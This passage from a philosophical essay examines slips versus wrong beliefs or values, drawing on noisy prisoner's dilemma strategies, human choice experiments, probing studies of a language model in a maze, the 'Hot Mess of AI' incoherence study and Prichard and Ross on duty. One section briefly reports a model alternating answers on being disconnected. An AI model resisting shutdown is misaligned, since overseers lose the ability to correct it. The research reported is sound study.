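| Tit for tat | 1 per round until the next slip | 2.25 | 1.07 |
| Generous tit for tat | 3 on average | 2.97 | 2.36 |
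| Contrite tit for tat | 2 | 2.98 | 1.07 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | 2.95 | 2.99 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 2.99 | 4.94 |

All the repairs recover nearly the whole loss, but some are much easier to exploit than others. *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* (Timmermans, 2021) describes a general trade-off in which the strategies that perform best under noise are the most forgiving, but forgiving players are also easier to exploit. With these payoffs, a constant defector earns slightly more against a win-stay, lose-shift player than another win-stay, lose-shift player would. The defector would earn less against a more cautious version that returns to cooperation only some of the time after both players defect.

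Contrite tit for tat has the best results of the three repairs, but its success depends on the other player's strategy. Suppose Ann is contrite and Ben uses ordinary tit for tat. If Ann slips, she accepts one punishment and cooperation resumes. But if Ben slips, Ann punishes him, he copies her punishment, and they keep retaliating. If Ann were generous instead, she could end a feud no matter who started it.

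This explains a result in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995), which compared all three repairs using tournaments, simulations and theoretical analysis. Generous tit for tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrite tit for tat was even better at quickly restoring cooperation.

### When a player misreads a move

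A player can also make the right move and have the other player misread it. In ordinary tit for tat, this has the same effect as a slip. If Ben mistakes Ann's cooperation for a defection, he defects in the next round, she copies him in the round after that, and they start to take turns defecting.

Contrition does not help when one player misperceives the other's move. Suppose Ann and Ben both use contrite tit for tat and cooperate in round 2, but Ben thinks Ann defected. He defects in round 3, believing he is justified. Ann knows she cooperated, so she considers his defection unjustified and punishes him in round 4. Ben, who regards the matter as settled, has cooperated again by then, so he sees her punishment as a new offence. He retaliates in round 5, and the feud continues with both players convinced they are in the right.

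After a slip, both players agree about who defected and therefore who should accept the punishment, but after a misreading their records differ and neither thinks it was at fault. Accordingly, Boerlijst and colleagues found that contrite tit for tat does very well when the only errors are in implementation, but can't persist when there are also errors in perception.

The other two repairs work for both kinds of error. A generous player eventually forgives a defection, whether real or misread. With win-stay, lose-shift, Ben's misreading makes him defect in round 3. Ann gets 0 and switches, so both defect in round 4, and both cooperate in round 5.

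Ben defects because of a false belief, so his misreading isn't an execution error. The sufficiency claim can therefore account for his first defection, but not for Ann's slip. Someone who saw only the alternating moves couldn't tell whether a misreading or a slip had started them.

### How people respond to slips

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people play when their moves sometimes go wrong. The 384 participants played on computers at Harvard, and after each round the game with the same partner had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing. Cooperating took 2 points from a player and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session, while defecting changed neither player's score.

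In the main sessions, the computer changed each intended move to its opposite with probability 1/8. For the highest benefit, Fudenberg and colleagues also ran sessions with an error rate of 1/16 and with no errors. Everyone knew the error rate. Players learned when the computer had changed their own move, but saw only what their partner had done, not what the partner had intended.

When cooperation gave the partner only 3 points, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds in their last four games. With benefits of 4, 5 and 8, they cooperated in 49, 61 and 59 per cent. The results for the highest benefit show how the error rate affected people's play:

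| Error rate | Rounds in which people cooperated | Cooperated after a partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

The third column shows leniency, which is Fudenberg and colleagues' term for being slow to punish, and the fourth shows forgiveness. Both were higher with errors than without. Many participants said they had let a first defection pass because they assumed it was an error. An error rate of 1/16 didn't reduce cooperation, but a rate of 1/8 did.

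People were also somewhat less lenient at an error rate of 1/8 than at 1/16, which is surprising, because a defection should be easier to excuse when slips are more common. This may be partly because more people always meant to defect at the higher rate, an estimated 23 per cent compared with 5 per cent at the lower one.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated these shares by finding the mix of 20 strategies that made the recorded choices most likely. Hardly anyone used win-stay, lose-shift. With the highest benefit and an error rate of 1/8, the most common cooperative strategy was tit for two tats, in which a player defects only after two defections in a row. It accounted for 20 per cent of players. Another 12 per cent waited for two defections in a row but then punished twice. At an error rate of 1/16, an estimated 42 per cent waited for three defections in a row. Some people were lenient but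 unforgiving, and stopped cooperating for good after two or three rounds with a defection.

If both players use tit for two tats, a single slip provokes no retaliation and lowers their combined score by only 1 point under the payoffs in Axelrod's game. But an opponent can exploit the strategy by defecting every other round, which never triggers retaliation. Only a negligible share of the participants did this.

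Leniency also raised scores when the benefit of cooperation was highest. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that, given how the others played, tit for two tats would average 29.7 points per game, compared with 29.0 for tit for tat, 25.4 for win-stay, lose-shift, and 21.0 for always defecting. Tit for tat came close partly because the games lasted only about eight rounds, which limited the losses from repeated retaliation. With the lowest benefit, however, always defecting earned the most.

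The lenient participants seem to have drawn a sensible conclusion from the error rate rather than acted out of kindness. At the end of each session, participants could share money with a stranger, and the lenient ones gave no more than the others.

FORRT's replication atlas entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and records it as successful. The atlas counts a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction, so the result supports the general pattern more than the exact share of each strategy.

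### The hand and the rule

In the feud that follows Ann's slip, both players do what they intend. Even if both keep slipping once in 100 moves, 99 per cent of their defections in the long run are intentional. The slips start the feuds, but the loss becomes permanent because the players' rule is to answer every defection with another. If players could see and copy each other's intentions instead of their moves, a slip would affect only its own round.

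An agent that knows about slips can do much better, even if the other player sticks to tit for tat. Suppose Ben keeps copying Ann, but she means to cooperate every time. With a 1 per cent error rate, she averages 2.96 points per round, instead of the 2.25 she would get with tit for tat. As at the control panel, we can divide the loss into two parts. Ann loses 0.75 points per round to slips if she uses tit for tat. Foresight would prevent 0.71 of that loss, and the other 0.04 would remain. Fudenberg and colleagues found the same weakness in their game, where always cooperating was a better reply to tit for tat than tit for tat itself, except when the benefit was lowest.

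Most of the damage is therefore compatible with the sufficiency claim. An agent that uses tit for tat in a long game against a copy of itself either has a false belief about how often hands slip or hasn't worked out what follows from a correct one. Against such an opponent, an agent with correct values and beliefs can avoid all but 0.04 points of the loss.

Against a less forgiving opponent, this unavoidable loss can be much larger. Suppose Ben cooperates until either player defects and then defects forever. With a 1 per cent error rate, the first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average. From then on, the best Ann can do is defect too, which earns her about 1 point per round. Even if her values, beliefs and decisions are all correct, the number of points she loses from a slip depends on Ben's rule.

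One person's slips can also make it harder for another to correct a false belief. In the sessions with the highest benefit and an error rate of 1/8, 16 per cent of participants defected in more than 85 per cent of rounds, although cooperating would have earned them more. Always defecting is the best reply if everyone else always defects, and Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that participants who believed others were doing so may have had trouble learning that they were wrong. They rarely cooperated themselves, and when a partner cooperated, they couldn't tell whether it was intentional.

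## How much observed error is noise rather than wrong goals or beliefs?

Fudenberg and colleagues knew how often moves went wrong in their experiment because their computer changed them. Usually an observer sees only what someone did. Someone who presses red on the panel may have slipped, or may have wanted to hear the alarm. We can always think of a preference that would make a single choice the right one, however odd it is.

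An observer who misjudges the noise may also misjudge the goal. In one animation from Alanqary and colleagues, an agent heading for a red gem used a key on the first of two doors without collecting the other keys it needed, and got stuck at the second. As soon as it opened the first door, people were confident that it wanted the red gem, although they could see that it would never get there. At that point, a computer model that allowed only for random errors in single moves assigned less probability to the red gem and more to a yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. Because the model did not allow for planning errors, it treated the bad plan as evidence of a different goal.

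An observer can get better evidence by offering the same choice again, since a fixed preference can't explain two different answers. They can also use a choice in which one option is better by any sensible standard. But preferences may change between the two occasions, and an error that happens every time, such as a finger always landing a centimetre too far to the right, looks just like a preference.

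### How often people reverse a choice

Psychologists and economists often study noise with gambles, because they can state the prizes and probabilities in plain numbers and so rule out most errors of perception. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reviews this research. In a classic 1951 study, Mosteller and Nogee repeatedly asked people whether they wanted to bet on beating a particular hand at poker dice, for fixed gains and losses. People gave inconsistent answers, especially when playing and declining were close in expected value.

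A later review found that when two gambles have similar expected values, people reverse their choice about 25 per cent of the time when they see the same pair again. Some of these reversals are systematic, because people tend to choose safer options as an experiment goes on. But in work by Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) and by Bardsley and colleagues (2009), more than 14 per cent of repeated choices were still inconsistent after allowing for this. Practice doesn't remove the inconsistency, since Spicer and colleagues (2024) still found a substantial amount between the 11th and 12th repetitions.

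We can work out how often people would have to slip to produce these figures. Suppose someone always prefers the same gamble but picks the other one by mistake with probability e, independently each time. Their two answers differ if they slip on exactly one of the two occasions, which has probability

2e(1 − e)

A reversal rate of 25 per cent would require e to be about 15 per cent, and a reversal rate of 14 per cent would require e to be about 8 per cent. Both are high rates of slips for people pressing one of two keys at their own pace.

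### Trembles, miscalculations and changing tastes

Economists have used three main models of such inconsistency. In the simplest, people choose the wrong option with a constant probability, whatever the options are. Economists also call this a tremble, but use the word more broadly than we do here. Sanborn and colleagues explain that researchers have attributed constant errors to misreading and inattention as well as to pressing the wrong key, and a person who misreads a gamble has a false belief about it.

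In a Fechner model, which takes its name from the psychologist Gustav Fechner, people estimate the value of each option with some random error and choose the one that seems better. Hey and Orme (1994) used a model of this type. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A) = Φ((V_A − V_B) / s)

Here V_A and V_B are how much options A and B are truly worth to the person, s is the standard deviation of the error in comparing them, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Mistakes become rarer as the difference in value grows, much as in quantal response equilibrium.

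In a random preference model, people compare the options without error, but their tastes vary. Each time they choose, they draw a utility function at random from some range and pick the best option according to it. Someone may feel cautious when they first see a pair of gambles and bold when they see it again.

The three models make different predictions about a pair in which one gamble dominates the other, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amount. Sanborn and colleagues give the following example. Gamble A offers a 15 per cent chance of £30 and a 10 per cent chance of £10. Gamble B offers a 10 per cent chance of £30 and a 15 per cent chance of £10. If u is the person's utility function, the difference between the two in expected utility is

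[0.15 · u(30) + 0.10 · u(10)] − [0.10 · u(30) + 0.15 · u(10)] = 0.05 · [u(30) − u(10)]

A is better than B for anyone who would rather have £30 than £10, however they feel about risk, so a person whose tastes vary should never choose B. But A's expected value is only £1 higher (£5.50 against £4.50), so someone who often miscalculates by that much should choose B fairly often.

The next table shows how often each of three invented people would choose the option with the lower expected value, in this pair and in two others where neither option dominates. The first person cares only about expected value and trembles on 2 per cent of choices. The second also cares only about expected value but makes an error with a standard deviation of £1 when comparing options. The third has the utility function u(x) = x^α, with α varying evenly between 0.6 and 0.9 from one choice to the next. A lower α makes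 this person more cautious.

| Options | Constant tremble | Fechner error | Random preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A, or gamble B, which A dominates | 2% | 16% | 0% |
| 55% chance of £10, or £4.50 for certain | 2% | 16% | 50% |
| 55% chance of £10, or £2.50 for certain | 2% | 0.1% | 0% |

People are rarely inconsistent when one gamble dominates the other. Sanborn and colleagues report inconsistency rates of 2.39 per cent in a study by Loomes and Sugden (1998) and 5.48 per cent in one by Spicer and colleagues. A constant tremble can't explain why these rates are so far below 25 per cent, and a simple Fechner model can explain this only if the options in the dominance pairs were also much further apart in value. A random preference model correctly predicts fewer inconsistencies when one gamble dominates, but it predicts none at all, so it needs a small tremble as well.

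If the two rates count how often people gave different answers to the same question, the formula above puts the tremble at about 1.2 per cent in the first study and 2.8 per cent in the second. These are upper limits for execution errors, because some of the people who chose a dominated gamble had probably misread it. If trembles are equally common in other choices, they account for between a tenth and a fifth of the 25 per cent reversal rate, and for no more than about two fifths of the 14 per cent that remained after controls. These estimates are rough because the figures come from different experiments.

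The low rates have other possible explanations. People may check whether one gamble dominates the other before weighing them, as Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed, or their errors may depend on the pair of options in some more complex way. Sanborn and colleagues consider varying preferences a simpler explanation than either. But if people do spot dominance and miscalculate only when neither gamble dominates, most reversals are errors of calculation rather than changes in preference.

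On both accounts, most of the inconsistency is compatible with the sufficiency claim. A person whose taste for risk changes from minute to minute may do exactly what they want each time, although we might doubt that values which change for no reason are correct. A person who miscalculates chooses badly because they misjudge what the gamble is worth to them. Only the remaining 1 to 3 per cent might be cases where someone chose correctly but pressed the wrong key.

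### Noise in the thinking

In tasks with a right answer, researchers can locate the noise more precisely. In an experiment by Drugowitsch and colleagues (2016), people saw a series of striped patches and combined the evidence from their angles to decide which category was correct. An error in pressing the key can happen only once per decision, whereas errors in adding up the evidence accumulate with each patch. Researchers can also separate adding errors from visual errors by varying the number of categories, because misjudging an angle distorts the evidence for all the categories together, while an adding error can affect only one category's total.

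Noise in the calculation explained almost all of the difference between people's answers and ideal ones. Drugowitsch and colleagues also showed people the same series more than once to separate random errors from systematic ones, such as always giving some patches too much weight. They attributed about two thirds of the remaining shortfall to randomness. So people were mostly unreliable in reaching a conclusion, not in reporting it. Someone who adds up the evidence wrongly ends up with a credence the evidence doesn't support, which is an error of belief.

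Sanborn and colleagues think that much of this noise is useful. Exact calculation with probabilities would be far too slow for a brain, so they propose that the brain samples possible explanations one at a time. Suppose someone sees a spotted cat that is a cheetah with probability 0.8 and a leopard with probability 0.2. A standard sampling method starts with one explanation and considers switching to the other. It always switches to a more probable explanation, and switches to a less probable one with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, here 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. In the long run, it spends 80 per cent of its time on the cheetah and 20 per cent on the leopard, matching their probabilities. Without the random switches to the less probable explanation, it would never return to the leopard after reaching the cheetah.

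Their main evidence is the pattern of the noise. In one experiment, people tried to press a key every three seconds, up to 1,000 times. Very large changes from one interval to the next were more common than they would have been if errors were independent and followed a bell curve. Large changes also tended to follow other large changes, and errors resembled those from long before. Some sampling methods produce all of these patterns, but simply adding independent noise to each response does not.

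Random choices can still make people win less often. When people choose repeatedly between options that win with different probabilities, they tend to choose each option about as often as it wins. If one option wins 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, matching those rates wins 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time, whereas always choosing the better option wins 70 per cent. But it makes sense to try the worse option occasionally if the payoffs may change. Findling and colleagues (2021) found that noise in how people update their estimates is adaptive when payoffs are volatile.

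The sampling theory explains the patterns well, but it doesn't follow that the brain makes noise because noise is useful. A useful process may tolerate noise it can't avoid. The argument also applies only to thinking, not to pressing buttons, since an agent may benefit from briefly considering the leopard but not from pressing the red button by mistake.

But if slips cluster, as timing errors do, the calculations for long tasks need adjusting. Suppose an agent slips on 1 per cent of steps on average, but never slips on half of its days and slips on 2 per cent of steps on the other half. It would complete 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 57 per cent of 100-step tasks, rather than the 37 per cent it would complete if its slips were independent.

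### Beliefs, values and moves in a maze

Researchers can record everything that happens inside a language model, whereas they can't directly observe what a person believed when they acted. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this access to estimate a model's beliefs, values and actions separately. The model, gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small one from OpenAI, had to cross a maze drawn in text on a 9 × 9 grid by collecting a key, passing through a locked door and reaching a goal. At every step, the prompt showed the whole grid and whether the model was carrying the key. The model wrote out its reasoning and then chose one of four directions. A planning program can work out the best moves in such a maze exactly.

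To estimate beliefs, Okcu and colleagues trained probes, which are small programs that predict a fact about the maze from the numbers inside the model. One predicted the agent's position, another whether it had the key, and a third whether the door was open. Together, the probes gave a probability q(s) for each of the 142 possible states of the maze. The researchers took one reading just before the model began to reason and another just before it gave its answer. For the earlier reading, they made the model choose a direction without reasoning.

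To estimate values, they worked backwards from the model's moves. They looked for a value for each state that would make the observed moves likely, assuming that the model tended to move to states with higher values. The assumed link between values and moves was the same logit formula that McKelvey and Palfrey used for players who err. Let g(s, a) be the estimated value of the state that move a leads to from s. The expected value of a move is then

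V(a) = Σₛ q(s) · g(s, a)

If the model makes move a, its expected regret is the value it loses on average compared with the best move in each state. Okcu and colleagues divide this into two parts:

R = max_b V(b) − V(a)

I = Σₛ q(s) · max_b g(s, b) − max_b V(b)

R, the "belief-action gap", is the loss from not making the best move given the estimated beliefs. I is the loss from not knowing the true state.

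Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probes give a 70 per cent chance that the way to the right is clear. If it is clear, moving right is worth 10 and moving up is worth 4. If it is blocked, moving right is worth 0 and moving up is worth 6. The expected value is 7 for moving right and 4.6 for moving up. An agent that knew whether the way was clear would average 0.7 · 10 + 0.3 · 6 = 8.8, so I is 8.8 − 7 = 1.8. R is 7 − 4.6 = 2.4 if the model moves up and zero if it moves right.

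A tremble would contribute to R, but so would a bad decision. R therefore covers everything that can go wrong between having beliefs and values and performing an act. These were the averages over 3,194 decisions:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R, the belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| I, the value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret, R + I | 0.681 | 0.582 |

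After the model reasoned, its moves fitted its estimated beliefs and values better, and R fell by 43 per cent. R also fell from 0.316 to 0.199 on the 762 decisions in states absent from the probes' training data.

The rise in I is odd, because reasoning about a maze shouldn't make its layout less clear to the model. Yet the probes identified the agent's exact position 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13 per cent after, and their accuracy about the key fell from 100 to 89.5 per cent. The model may have become less certain of its position, or its activations may by then have been more related to the coming move.

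There are stronger reasons not to treat R as a measure of trembling. Okcu and colleagues inferred the values from the same sort of moves that they then used those values to judge. After reasoning, the estimated values predicted only 45.2 per cent of moves from states left out of the fitting, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. R can never be negative, so a model that acted perfectly on its beliefs and values would still seem to have a gap whenever the estimates were wrong. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so a unit of value may not mean the same in both columns of the table, which could explain some of the fall in R.

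The study tested one model in one maze layout. The experimenters set the model's temperature to 0.7, so it picked its words partly at random. At a temperature of zero, a language model always picks the most probable next word, and higher temperatures make it pick other words more often. Some of the gap could therefore come from this added randomness.

### Where the model went wrong

Other results from the same study better show where the errors arise. For 1,276 decisions, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a direction immediately. At the last of these points, the forced choice always matched the move the model went on to make. If the model slipped at the final step in one of every 400 decisions on average, there would be only about a 4 per cent chance of seeing no mismatch. The results therefore show no sign of the model settling on one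 move and then making another. However, the test covers only the end of the process, since the earlier reasoning may already have settled the answer.

The model's preferred move switched six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning, and was among the best available at only 77 per cent of the points tested. False beliefs about the maze don't seem to explain most of these switches. The researchers asked the model six questions about its current situation, such as whether there was a wall to its left. Only 14 of the 682 switches came with a change in whether any answer was correct. In 66 of the 161 switches from a good move to a bad one, all six answers were correct both before and after.

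In three cases, the model moved into a wall although it correctly answered that the way was blocked. This resembles Norman's drive home without the fish, because he too could have given the right answer if asked. But there were only three cases, and the researchers asked their questions in a separate run, which may have brought out information the model had not used when it chose its move.

Many of these errors seem to be errors in the decision rather than false beliefs or slips, so they are a bigger problem for the decision reading of the sufficiency claim than for the act reading. A defender of the claim can reply that the six questions covered only the agent's immediate surroundings. A model that knows where the walls are may still have a false belief about which route is shortest.

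### Thirty answers to the same question

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took a different approach and ran models on the same tasks at least 30 times. Their question was whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They split each model's error into squared bias and variance, using the relation set out in the first section. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence:

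error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

The calculation is easiest to follow for programming tasks, where automatic tests check the model's code. Suppose the code passes a test in a fraction p of runs. The average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). For a single test, error-incoherence is therefore p. A model that passes a test 80 per cent of the time has an error of 0.2, of which 0.04 is squared bias and 0.16 is variance.

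Over many tests, error-incoherence depends on how the failures are spread. A model that passes half of the tests every time and fails the other half every time has an error-incoherence of 0. A model with an even chance of passing each test on each run has the same average score but an error-incoherence of 0.5. GPT-5 falls in between on METR's medium-length tasks. Its results varied on a third of them, and if it had an even chance of passing each of those, its error-incoherence would have been about 0.17.

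Hägele and colleagues tested the 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included difficult science and general knowledge questions, programming problems, and questions about a model's attitudes, for instance to being switched off. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

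Their most consistent result was that errors were more scattered when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions could cause both long reasoning and scattered answers, so for each question they compared the runs with more than the median amount of reasoning to those with less. The longer runs were about as accurate, but their errors were much more scattered.

The effect of model size was mixed. On easy general knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors. On the hardest questions, larger models made less consistent errors, though this trend was noisy. In the imitation task, as models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that larger models won't necessarily make more consistent errors. In their summary of the study, they suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than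 the pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Objections to the study

RobertM argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the term "incoherence" is misleading because it measures only the share of error that is variance, however large or small the error is. A model with tiny errors that are nearly all variance counts as highly incoherent, while a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. A commenter on the post adds that in some games the best strategy is to choose at random, so a perfect player's moves would look like noise. The study's tasks don't reward random choice, so this doesn't affect its results, but it matters for applying the measure more widely.

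RobertM also thinks the results on model size weigh against the paper's emphasis. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, larger models made more consistent errors on four of the five groups of questions and slightly less consistent errors on the hardest group. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, accepted that parts of the summary had been sloppy and revised it, but maintains that greater ability doesn't reliably make errors more consistent and that the result about length is extremely robust.

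*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* disputes what the result about length means. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while longer arguments can support more. If so, longer runs would give more varied answers because of the question, regardless of which model was answering it.

Another result suggests that length isn't the cause. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, most models' errors became slightly more consistent. If long reasoning itself scattered the answers, the errors should have become less consistent. It seems more likely that a model reasons for longer when it has trouble settling on an answer, and that this trouble also scatters the answers. The study is therefore good evidence that long runs and inconsistent errors occur together, but not that one causes the other.

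### Slip or change of mind?

Even if we accept all the measurements, variance between runs can come from changes in belief or input as well as from execution error. For the main results on science questions, Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini to state how probable each answer was. If a model gives an answer a probability of 90 per cent in one run and 20 per cent in the next, its stated beliefs have changed, and each answer may still match what it believed in that run. The runs also began with different sets of worked examples, ten sets for each question, so some of the variance comes from differences in input.

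In the imitation task, the researchers set the temperature to zero, so the models' outputs contained no randomness. The variance came from 4,096 different starting points. A model that went wrong in a different direction from each starting point had high variance, even though it would have repeated each error exactly from the same starting point. Its errors are less like noise than like false beliefs about which way to go.

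The programming tasks and the questions about attitudes are closer to the case of a person who faces the same choice twice. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected in almost every run. But if a model reasons its way to a different answer each time and then gives that answer, it has carried out its decision correctly. Its beliefs or values are unstable, and at least some of them must be wrong.

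Something like a slip may still occur earlier, during the model's reasoning. When the temperature is above zero, a model sometimes writes a word other than the most probable one, and a single sentence can change what follows. Okcu and colleagues showed this by adding a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct. When the model had assigned a probability below 70 per cent to the move it would eventually make, the added sentence changed its preferred move every time. Even when that probability was 95 per cent or more, the sentence changed the preferred move in 62.5 per cent of cases. Neutral sentences did so in only 9.6 per cent. So an unlucky word near the start could lead a model to a conclusion it wouldn't otherwise have reached, and it would then act on that conclusion without any further error.

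Whether the unlucky word is a tremble depends on what we count as an act. If only the final answer counts, the word is part of how the model forms its beliefs. If writing each word is an act, and the most probable word is the intended one, the model trembles all the time. But nothing suggests that the most probable word is what the model intends, and its designers add this randomness on purpose, as with the random moves of the agent on the cliff.

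The split between bias and variance also depends on the temperature. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 60 per cent of runs and another in 40 per cent. Its errors on both questions are partly variance. If the developers set the temperature to zero, every run will give the same answer to each question. Say that answer is right for the first question and wrong for the second. The model's error is then entirely bias, although its knowledge and goals have not changed.

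## Is an act that went wrong through a slip a wrong act?

Suppose we know for certain that an error was a slip. A nurse is setting a pump to give a patient 2 milligrams of a drug per hour. She has read the chart correctly, wants the patient to recover, and reaches for the 2 on the keypad, but her finger lands on the 5 next to it. The patient gets two and a half times the right dose. If she acted wrongly, her case is a counterexample to the sufficiency claim. Whether she did depends on what we mean by "right".

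W. D. Ross, in *The General Nature of What Is Right*, calls an act right if it is morally suitable to the situation, which includes both the facts and the agent's thoughts about them. An act is objectively right if it suits the facts and subjectively right if it suits the thoughts. One of his examples is mailing a book you promised to return to a friend. Sending it carelessly is objectively right if it arrives anyway because someone at the post office was alert, and sending it carefully is subjectively right even if it gets lost. Ross's subjective standard is what the agent actually thinks. If the agent is as confident of each thing as its evidence warrants, this is the same as what its evidence supports.

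The distinction is enough to deal with false beliefs. If somebody has swapped the coloured caps at the control panel, pressing the button that looks green is objectively wrong but subjectively right. But it doesn't help with slips. When an agent reaches for green and hits red, pressing red is the worst act available given the facts, and also the worst given everything the agent believes. We have to decide as well whether to judge what the agent did or what it tried to do. Suppose the agent hits red once in a hundred times when it reaches for green, so that reaching for green is its best choice, and this is one of the times it misses:

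| | Judged by the facts | Judged by the agent's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing red | wrong | wrong |
| Reaching for green | wrong | right |

The attempt is wrong when judged by the facts, because this time it loses 100 and reaching for blue would have earned 8. The agent could not have known this. The sufficiency claim therefore holds only if an agent's conduct is judged by what it attempts, given the evidence it has.

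### A duty to try

H. A. Prichard defended this combination in his 1932 lecture "Duty and Ignorance of Fact" (in *Moral Writings*, 2002). Ross had thought that our duty is to do whatever will in fact have the right result, but he says Prichard's lecture converted him, and he sets out its argument at length.

Prichard considers a driver coming out of a side road onto a main road. On the objective view, the driver has a duty to slow down only if there is traffic. A driver who slows down and finds the road empty would have to conclude that there was no duty to do so, but we think that drivers should slow down in any case. The objective view also makes it impossible to know our duties. If someone has fainted, for example, nobody can be certain beforehand whether shouting will revive them.

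Prichard then asks what people do when they move a hand, and answers that they set themselves to move it. This is a mental activity, which he later preferred to call "willing", and the movement is a result that usually follows. Someone who has become paralysed without knowing it can set themselves to move in the same way, and nothing will happen. So people can't be certain that they are able to move a hand, let alone thread a needle. Prichard concludes that we are never obliged to do something, only to set ourselves to do it. Ross agrees, on the grounds that only the effort belongs to the person, and whether the movement follows depends on causal laws and the state of the person's body.

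On this view, the nurse did her duty, because she set herself to press the 2, just as she does on days when her finger lands on it. Her slip is therefore not a counterexample to the sufficiency claim.

Prichard denies that there was ever a duty to press a particular button. This goes further than treating attempts or decisions as an agent's options, because a decision theorist who does that can still say that the agent did something wrong when it hit the red button.

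His view has some odd consequences. Ross accepts that nobody can have a claim to have their life saved, only a claim to someone's effort to save it. By the same reasoning, the patient got everything the nurse owed them. Yet the nurse would surely say that she gave the wrong dose. A follower of Prichard can reply that "wrong" here means only that the dose differed from the chart, and isn't a moral criticism, any more than it is in "wrong number". Once she notices the error, she has a new duty to try to correct it. But any colleague who noticed would have that duty too, so it doesn't explain why she in particular should apologise.

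Debts raise a similar problem. Suppose you owe someone £100, but your finger slips as you type the account number and the money goes to a stranger. You still owe £100. According to Prichard, you fulfilled your obligation and then acquired another one just like it. A simpler account is that your obligation was to pay and you haven't yet done so.

The example of the paralysed person shows that success depends on things outside our control. To conclude from this that we have no duty to succeed, we must also assume that our duties can't extend beyond what we fully control. Ross treats this assumption as obvious, but someone who thinks the nurse owed her patient the right dose has no reason to accept it.

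Even if Prichard is right, other execution errors are still a problem for the sufficiency claim. Suppose the nurse means to give a drug at noon and forgets. She never sets herself to give it, so she breaches even the kind of duty Prichard recognises. But her values haven't changed, and if asked at noon, she could have said that the patient needed the drug.

Slips of habit are also hard to classify. On Amaya's account, the police officer Mehserle intentionally drew from one holster while meaning to draw the taser in the other. He set himself to draw the taser, but he also set himself to make the wrong movement for drawing it, so it is unclear whether he did what Prichard would say he ought to have done. Prichard's argument works best for cases like an unsteady finger, where the agent makes the right effort and only the movement goes wrong.

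### Blame without a bad motive or a careless choice

One could also say that the nurse acted wrongly but isn't to blame. According to most accounts of responsibility, a person is to blame only if she has a moral defect and no excuse. The nurse cared about her patient and was doing her best, so it is hard to find a moral defect in her.

Santiago Amaya and John Doris challenge this approach in "No Excuses: Performance Mistakes in Morality" (2015). They argue that people sometimes violate moral norms through performance mistakes, and that it often seems reasonable to hold them responsible, although neither their moral qualities nor the usual excuses account for what happened. Those excuses are ignorance and outside force, but the nurse knew the right dose and nobody jogged her arm. If Amaya and Doris are right, correct values and beliefs don't guarantee that an agent will act rightly or even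 avoid blame.

A common reply is that the blame must trace back to an earlier careless choice. Perhaps the nurse started her shift without sleep, or chatted to a colleague while she typed. Philosophers often say the same about people who do wrong out of ignorance, such as a doctor who gives a harmful treatment because she never bothered to read the new guidelines. Goodrich defends the moderate view that such people are at least partly culpable for what they do unwittingly, but accepts that it has proved difficult to explain how being culpable for the earlier act makes someone culpable for the later one.

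We can trace the blame back only if there was an earlier fault. If an agent at the panel slips often enough to make blue the better choice, it is careless to reach for green. But an agent that slips only once in a hundred tries is not careless to reach for green, so when it hits red, there is no earlier fault to blame it for.

Many everyday slips are probably like this. The volunteers in Reason's diary study recorded nearly one error a day, and a culpable choice is unlikely to have preceded every one. The earlier fault may also be someone else's. In Mehserle's case, the people who organised the taser training may be partly responsible.

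It is less clear whether we should hold people responsible for slips not caused by an earlier fault, partly because holding someone responsible can mean different things. It seems reasonable to expect the nurse to report the error, apologise, and check the display more carefully in future. It seems less reasonable to resent her if we are sure she was rested, attentive and unhurried. People who do resent her may suspect some carelessness they can't see. Amaya and Doris therefore have a stronger case if responsibility means having to answer for what one has done than if it means deserving anger.

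### The lorry driver

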